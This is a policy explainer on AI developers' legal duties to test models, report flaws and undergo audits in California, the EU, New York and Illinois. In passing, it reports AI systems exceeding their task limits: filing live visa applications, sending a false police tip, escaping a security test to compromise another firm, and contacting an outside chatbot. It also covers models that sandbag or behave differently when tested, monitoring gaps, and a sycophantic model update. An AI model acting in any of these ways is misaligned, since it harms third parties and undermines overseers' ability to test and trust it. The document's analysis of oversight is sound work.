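# Testing obligations for AI developers before and after release, and whether flaw reporting should be mandatory

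## Who must test, who may report, and what counts as a flaw

AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train general-purpose models, increasingly have a legal duty to test those models, publish the results and tell an authority when something goes wrong. Such duties are already in force in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. US federal law has no clear equivalent. Models can now work as agents, which browse websites, run code and send messages on their own to complete a task a person has set. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, note that federal law does not clearly require a company to report even a "breakout", in which an agent leaves its test environment and gets into other people's systems.

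Developers owe nearly all these duties to the public or the state. Much less law governs what a developer must do when an outsider reports a flaw that the company missed.

### From pledges to law

The first commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for falling short. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, told the White House that they would have their models tested before release and make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly describes the next attempt, SB 53, as "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, making California the first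 state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The State of California's SB 53 (2025) places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. In the act's findings, the legislature explained that it was moving beyond pledges because, although the major developers already published safety frameworks, documents on how they assess and limit severe risks, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". At the federal level, six companies signed a new pledge on September 29, 2026, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

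### The life of a model

A developer first trains the model. Over weeks or months, the developer's computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and then until it behaves roughly as its makers want. Only staff can examine the model at this point, but outsiders can now sometimes notice a fault. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts two cases. In 2026, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. In the other case, a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect this until late September, so for two months the police held evidence of a fault that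 the developer did not know about.

After training, staff usually use the model inside the company for coding and research before any customer sees it. The developer may also share it with invited evaluators, such as government institutes or private laboratories that test under an agreement. SB 53 does not count sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment. Invited evaluators may get deeper access than the public, but the developer sets the terms. Their work is one form of third-party evaluation, which covers all testing by people who do not work for the developer, invited or not. An audit, by contrast, is an independent check on whether the company follows its safety framework and the law.

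After a model's release, many more people can find its flaws. Independent researchers test it without asking permission, users run into failures while working, and people who have never used it may be harmed by it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI*, a study of 12 systems for reporting AI faults, that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly once a model is used in settings that nobody considered during development. Longpre and colleagues build reporting tools, so one would expect them to hold this view, but events in the summer of 2026 gave it some support. An OpenAI security test got loose and compromised another AI company's systems, and developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these incidents had not come to light before, which means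 that either nobody had looked for them or nobody had reported them.

After release, developers often retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or give it new tools under the same product name, which complicates earlier claims about it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, where users cannot see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. A researcher who finds a failure may therefore be unable to prove later that it existed. SB 53 calls for new disclosures when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but leaves large developers to describe in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial.

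### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident, near miss

The basic terms have competing definitions, and which ones are used determines how much anyone would have to report. Suppose a chatbot has learned the names and home addresses of private people from its training data, and its developer's policy is that it must never give them out. A researcher finds that when she asks it to complete a half-written letter of complaint, it sometimes fills in a real person's address.

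The chatbot has a flaw under the definition from Longpre and colleagues, which covers any set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. This flaw is also a vulnerability, since a stalker could send the same request on purpose. Many flaws are not vulnerabilities. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two cases in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. These filings harmed clients and courts, but no attacker was involved. A reporting rule copied from software security, which focuses on attackers, would miss both cases.

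Safety engineers would call the letter trick a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines a hazard slightly differently in *Name it to tame it*, as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of a list of harms. An event or circumstance that does lead to one is an incident. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Longpre and colleagues also count a real-world violation of policy as an incident. So the hazard becomes an incident when an ordinary user asks for help with a letter and receives a stranger's address. If the researcher drew out a real person's address while testing, she arguably caused an incident herself. She could have demonstrated the flaw without exposing anyone else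 by trying to extract only her own address.

A near miss falls between a flaw and an incident. Unlike a flaw, which is a standing condition, a near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. For example, the chatbot writes the stranger's address into its reply, but the user's connection drops before the text arrives. Hoefer argues for recording near misses because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once.

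Agents have added another category, the control incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines it as an incident in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks the limits its operator set on the task or the safeguards that keep it under human oversight. ("Super intelligence" has been the federal government's official term for AI since an executive order of September 2026.) The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. A stalker's use of the letter trick would not qualify as a control incident, because the agencies treat actions that an adversary brings about as instructed. It would probably qualify if the same model, asked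 to tidy a user's inbox, sent the user's contact list to an outsider on its own initiative.

The law requires reporting only for much narrower classes of events. Even a leak of a million addresses would almost certainly not count as a "critical safety incident" in California, where the category centers on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. It might count as a "serious incident" in the European Union, where the definition includes infringements of fundamental rights.

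It is hard to say how many failures make a flaw, because a language model is probabilistic and the same request may produce an address only once in a thousand attempts. Cattell and colleagues use a narrower definition than Longpre's, "any unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope" of its design, and give the example of a spam filter. A report of one missed email is of little use to the filter's maker, and even thousands may change little, but a reliable way to get past the filter is worth reporting. McGregor and colleagues tried this approach at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants filed 200 reports against OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Reviewers sent most of the reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had given one example of a known kind of failure without evidence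 that it was systematic.

That standard looks too strict for private data. Cattell and colleagues themselves allow that some events are unacceptable even once, and a leaked home address is a good candidate. Their definition also depends heavily on the developer's documentation, so if a company never states what its model is for, outsiders cannot show a violation. The broader definition avoids this problem by including "implicit" policies, but it means more reports to sort.

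### Disclosure and repair

Over some thirty years of receiving reports from outsiders, software makers have settled on a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker about a weakness privately. The maker triages the report, judging its validity, severity and urgency, and has time to prepare a fix before anyone publishes. Users then learn of the weakness when they can act on it, and the finder has some evidence of good faith if there is a legal dispute. Many companies add a safe harbor, a promise not to pursue people who test and report under set conditions. Cattell and colleagues trace how the law came to support this practice. US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure. A public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, lists known weaknesses.

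All this assumes that the developer can fix the flaw. A programmer can patch ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, but the chatbot has no such lines to rewrite. The addresses it gives away are spread across its weights along with everything else it learned, and because its answers vary, there is no clean test of whether it is still exploitable. The developer could retrain it without the offending documents, at great expense and with some risk of changing other behavior. It would be cheaper to train the model to refuse such requests, or to filter out replies that look like addresses, but either safeguard might fail when someone asks in French. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which drew on interviews at 28 organizations, found no clear guidelines for patching a model and no clear way to check that the patched version works as well as the old one without the same weakness.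 According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), when other systems process a model's stored outputs, the old version, with its weakness, has to keep running alongside the new one for a while. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) therefore distinguishes patching a vulnerability from remediating it, which can mean taking the system out of service, and from mitigating it, which, like the address filter, only makes exploitation rarer or less damaging.

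The contrast with software is easy to overstate. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which a maker of installed software cannot do. Some faults also lie in the ordinary code around a model. While processing reports at DEF CON, the reviewers found that OLMo's safety filter responded to a harmful request by prompting the model again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. Engineers can change this without retraining the model. Models whose weights people have downloaded are the hardest to fix, because the developer's repairs don't reach copies already on other people's machines.

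### Three duties under one name

"Mandatory flaw reporting" can refer to three different laws. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sorts reporting systems along seven dimensions. The two most useful for distinguishing these laws are who sends and receives the report and how the duty is enforced.

One possible law would require developers to keep a channel open for flaw reports from outsiders, assess the reports they receive and act on the valid ones. The researcher with the letter trick could then count on a reply and, eventually, a fix. On this point, SB 53 requires only that a frontier developer publish some way for people to contact it.

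A second kind of law requires the developer to tell a government, or other developers, what it knows. The incident reporting laws are of this kind, although they mostly apply only after serious harm. Telling other developers matters because some flaws are transferable, meaning that they also affect models from other companies. If several developers trained on the same web pages, the letter trick might well work on all their chatbots. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors even in such cases, so whoever finds the flaw must write to each company separately.

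The third would require whoever finds the flaw, whether a researcher, user or victim, to report it. SB 53 allows members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the state but does not require them to. A duty on finders would penalize people for having looked, and could sometimes require them to break the law. If a model has generated sexual images of children, for example, even holding or submitting the evidence may be a crime.

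The current dispute is over the two duties on developers, which a legislature could enact separately. If a developer only had to receive reports and act on them, it might fix the letter trick quietly while its competitors' chatbots kept giving out addresses. Requiring it only to pass on what it knows would give it a reason to learn less about its own flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* warned in 2023, before any of these laws existed, that organizations "may actively prefer to avoid learning about vulnerabilities" in their AI systems.

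## Testing a model before release

Lawmakers have written more rules about publishing the results of pre-release tests than about running the tests. California requires large frontier developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarize what they found. The European Union requires developers to do the testing. Neither requires them to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

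These tests mostly cover a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A developer could run all of them without finding the letter trick, which gets a chatbot to reveal strangers' home addresses.

### From choosing the risks to publishing a report

A developer begins by choosing which risks to test for. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to help build better models. Lawmakers have drawn up their own lists. Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such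 as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The EU's list adds harmful manipulation of people to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The list is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules. In it, the company estimates the severity and probability of harm for each of these risks except manipulation, where it describes its approach as "still in the early stages".

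Staff then measure whether the model has the dangerous ability. In a cybersecurity test, they might give it a practice network and see whether it can break in. They may weaken its safeguards first, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Article 55 of the AI Act makes this step a legal duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess dangerous capabilities, but it sets no comparable standard for the tests, which developers choose themselves.

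Testers next attack the safeguards, a practice known as red teaming, by trying to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages, according to the company's account in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Article 55 requires developers to conduct and document such adversarial testing. SB 53 requires only that the framework describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check the safeguards against them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* interprets this as requiring frameworks to "include independent assessments", which seems too generous because the clause sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

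The developer compares the results with a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post from September 1, 2026, announced the first Critical rating, for the model Astra. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. California lets each developer define its own thresholds, and signatories of the EU code write their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable.

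The developer then decides whether to release the model. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. A Critical rating does not rule out release. For GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card OpenAI had published by mid-November, it meant stronger safeguards. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover how developers review their assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. Signatories of the EU code go further and commit to proceed only if they find the systemic risks acceptable, although they make that judgment themselves.

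The last step is a public report. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model, with basic facts such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. They do not have to disclose how many days outside evaluators had with the model or which version they saw, so readers may be unable to judge how useful the outside evaluation was. Signatories of the EU code send a fuller report to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary where one is needed.

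### Duties to test and powers to stop a release

| Rule | Duty to test | Duty to disclose | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Only what the developer's own framework promises | Public framework and summaries of results | None in advance; the state can sue over a broken framework |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 1, 2027) | Close to California's | Public framework and transparency report | Apparently none; the regulator can write further rules |
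| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | Documentation for the AI Office | None in advance; the Commission can later restrict or recall a model |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Yes, with outside evaluators in most cases | Report to the AI Office, public summary where needed | The developer must hold back a model if it finds the risks unacceptable |

SB 53, though labeled a transparency law, makes a large developer's promises legally binding, because the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A company that promised to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons, then skipped the test to meet a launch date, would break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless. The law's weakness is that the company chooses what to promise and can later loosen the promise, as long as it publishes the new version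 and a justification within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten principles for governing frontier AI and found only partial or vague alignment.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version closely tracks California's SB 53 in many respects. It appears to omit the prohibition. It also omits a requirement for third-party audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's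 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The amended act gives the New York Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's legislature gave no agency a similar power over testing. The New York department might therefore add detail that the statute lacks, although a rule requiring specific tests could be challenged as going beyond the law.

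In Europe, the act requires testing and the code provides most of the detail. As well as testing its model itself, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second covers a developer that looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. Both exceptions are sensible, but the developer initially decides whether they apply, and a small market for evaluators makes the second easier to use. A company that has not signed the code must still meet Article 55 and show by other means that it does. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model on the market, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict access or recall the model.

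### Testing that developers can decline

Governments also test models themselves, with the developers' consent. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs security agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*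 (2026).

Outsiders can learn little from this program. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not released the framework on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which take no money from AI developers, check the assessments. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a published cyber benchmark could guide attackers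 and let developers train for the test, but those risks don't justify withholding the starting date.

Informal pressure has had more visible effects than the order. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September it asked both developers to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to secure US systems first. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The administration had reversed its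 request by October 11, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testers lost and regained access within weeks without any change to the law in either country.

Developers' own procedures have become stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes what changes at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Before employees start using the model for ordinary work, staff test whether it tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors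 can follow what it is doing. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before public release, staff run a larger set of tests, and outsiders also test the most capable models. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI would like the evidence presented as a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But the post describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior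 that engineers did not predict. OpenAI's reviews may therefore rely for some time on documents that fall short of full safety cases.

The reviews are also internal. On November 16 OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. The assessors will probably have deeper access than they would get from using a finished model from outside for a few weeks. But OpenAI can end the pilot, and no other developer has to copy it. The staged reviews bind OpenAI in California only if they appear in the framework it publishes under SB 53. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal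 requirements, while its Frontier Governance Framework focuses on specific legal obligations. Because the state can enforce the published framework, OpenAI and other developers have a reason to leave ambitious promises out of it.

The most recent international pledge, the Paris Call, adds little to this. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. In the text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that never invites outside evaluators could sign this without changing its practices. Developers make firmer promises to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting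 models down, including during training and internal use. The US government, Google and Meta are not listed as signatories. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

### How much a mandatory test would catch

The events of September and October are a good argument for a legal duty, because British testers could not count on seeing a new model, for a reason unrelated to the model's risk. A duty would also apply to developers that sign no pledges, and it would protect a careful company from losing time to a rival that skips the tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to conduct evaluations before deployment. OpenAI stands to gain from uniform rules, so its support is weak evidence that they would work, but it does suggest that large developers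 could tolerate them.

How much a mandatory test would find depends partly on time. The red teamers who worked on GPT-4o had access for several months and saw versions from different stages of training. The US government now gets at most 30 days. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a security agency with prepared benchmarks can work faster than a hundred people exploring a model by hand. Still, models have become far more capable since 2024, and a model that can work on its own for hours takes longer to examine than one that answers questions. But a rule that required 90 days for each version would slow releases considerably, or else push developers to argue that an update was too small to count as a new model. A 90-day government review, as in the May draft, would have taken longer than the 11 weeks between Astra's Critical rating and the system card for GPT-6.2.

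Developers also choose most of the tests, and they can leave gaps without acting in bad faith. OpenAI has thresholds for the dangers it has studied longest but is still working out how to assess manipulation, so a model could pass every existing test and still be dangerous in a way that nobody measured. A government could write the tests instead, but EO 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, and its benchmarks are closed to outside criticism. Article 55 relies on "state of the art" protocols, which in practice come largely from the developers and the few laboratories that work with them. Independent evaluators who can add their own tests would help more than a longer list of compulsory ones.

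Models may also behave differently during testing. A model could detect artificial details, such as an invented company with three employees, and act more cautiously than it would in actual use. Testers would then record too low a failure rate, and more tests of the same kind would not correct it. A model could also stay under a capability threshold by deliberately performing badly. California's SB 53 counts a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer's controls as a critical safety incident if the deception demonstrably increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. That exception encourages developers to look for deception, but it also keeps some of the clearest warnings out of the reporting system.

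OpenAI has partial remedies for the gap between how models behave in tests and how they behave in use. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI staff test new models on replayed records of real coding work, which give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Before public release, they also review the alerts that monitors raised while employees were using the model. Real use provides better evidence than replays, provided the monitors detect the behavior that matters. A statute could require both practices but could not establish how large the gap is for a given model, because investigators can measure only the behavior they manage to observe.

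The hardest problem for a release rule is harm that occurs before release. The OpenAI security test that escaped containment in July 2026 compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full extent of the risk. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release, so a release rule would not have applied to it. A mandatory test of cyber capabilities might well have required the same kind of evaluation that went wrong. An Anthropic model also filed incomplete visa applications on a live government website during a test. Legislators who require tests of dangerous capabilities would need to set conditions for running them safely, or the tests could increase the danger they are meant to measure.

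Monitoring during training can limit such harm without preventing it. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise reached an outside chatbot and sent it questions. The company's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

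Existing law imposes few duties during this period. SB 53 requires frameworks to address risks from internal use, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers cannot check them. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, although signatories of the code commit to assess risks throughout a model's life. A testing duty would have to begin when training does, or at the latest when a model first gets tools and network access, to cover the July case. SB 1047 would have required developers to put safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a shutdown mechanism in place before they began training a model. SB 53 passed without those requirements,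 according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

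## Testing, monitoring and audits after release

A test result applies to one version of a model, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time of the test. After release, the developer changes the model, customers connect it to other software, and people look for ways around its safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an assessment that was accurate when finished can become misleading within days or weeks. American lawmakers have responded mainly with audits, which examine the company more than the model.

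### Why a passed test goes stale

Suppose the chatbot that gives away home addresses had passed a privacy test in which it could use only what it learned in training. The developer then adds web search and access to users' email. The chatbot can now look up addresses it never learned and write to the people who live there. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and retry failed steps. Better scaffolding can let a model complete a dangerous task that it failed in testing, even though its weights haven't changed.

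Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can weaken refusals that the developer trained in earlier, even if nobody intended that. This could happen when a business trains a chatbot further on its own customer letters. A safeguard that resisted every known attack at release may also fail a few months later because someone has published a new one.

Testers also cannot foresee every use, and there is little agreement among experts on which risks matter most, as the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, points out in its explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

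Updates can introduce flaws too. On April 25, 2025, almost a year after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI updated the model, and ChatGPT began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI said the following week that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and released the update anyway. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The red teamers who spent months testing GPT-4o in 2024 could not have caught the problem because they tested an earlier version.

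### Monitoring use and testing again

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it. Automated classifiers scan requests and replies for signs of misuse, and staff review what the classifiers flag. Someone who submits 300 half-written letters of complaint in one night, each about a different person, would stand out even if each request looked harmless. Normally only the developer sees the monitoring records, and it decides whether to block the account, add a filter, retrain the model or do nothing.

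California requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers could identify few of these incidents without some monitoring, but the law sets no minimum level of it. Monitoring also has gaps that a stricter law would not easily close. Classifiers detect what their designers thought to look for, and some business customers pay for the developer to keep no record of their conversations. Keeping records longer would make the letter trick easier to investigate, but it would also mean storing more private information that could leak.

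After an update, the developer can rerun its earlier tests and compare the results. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois has adopted California's rule requiring a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model. The report is public, but a bad result does not oblige the developer to withdraw the update. Such a law would not have helped with the GPT-4o update, since flattery is not a catastrophic risk.

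Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice accept more obligations, including lighter tests at set trigger points, such as when they give a model new tools. If they have reason to think their earlier case for a model's safety no longer holds, they must send the AI Office an updated report. If the reason is a change they made themselves, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to users. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

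The EU AI Act has a separate duty called post-market monitoring, a term from the regulation of medical devices and other products. Article 72 applies it to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from the businesses that use it. This monitoring must follow a written plan that regulators can inspect. If the system no longer meets the law's requirements, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

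A general-purpose model is not automatically high-risk, so the code sets out separate post-market monitoring for models with systemic risk. Developers can gather user feedback, search public forums for signs of misuse and analyze usage records in ways that protect privacy. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access to the model. Developers use the findings in their report to the AI Office. As before release, the developer is the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable. If it concludes that a risk no longer is, it must reduce the risk and may have to restrict the model or take it off the market.

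### The case for checking the company

All these mechanisms depend on the developer's account of its own work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends starting from that account and then checking it. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 therefore relies on developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify the developers' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

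So far, California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The state can sue a developer that violates its own framework, but only if it learns of the violation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without strong outside verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The paper quotes the working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. That group cited the tobacco industry as proof that companies can distort public understanding despite the available evidence.

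Ziosi and co-authors accept part of this. They call SB 53 a first step and write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Some contributors to their report are close to the system it assesses. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

### Illinois requires audits

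Illinois has gone further than California or New York. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the act and assesses its internal controls, the procedures and responsibilities meant to keep it in compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares these audits with those that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms.

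The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, would require a developer to give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything it publishes under the act. To protect its secrets, the developer could make the auditor read the materials on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor would then write a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", explaining any material deviations and recommending improvements. The report would also cover the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the authority they need.

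Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details even when these officials ask for access. The public is unlikely to read any of these reports before 2028.

The Senate's version does not require developers to follow the auditor's recommendations. But deviating from the framework can itself break the law, so the auditor's report could give the attorney general evidence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The published finding may matter more than the fine to a company with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

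Such an audit could catch a developer that had promised to repeat its biological weapons tests after every major update but had stopped. It would probably miss the letter trick, which is not a catastrophic risk.

### California regulates the auditors

Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that deal with the people who perform audits. Neither orders an AI developer to hire them.

SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designation, explain how to apply and decide how it will suspend an organization that misrepresents its work or has serious conflicts of interest. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each designated organization must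 report to the agency and the legislature every year on its standards, methods and funding, but does not have to give them its findings about any company.

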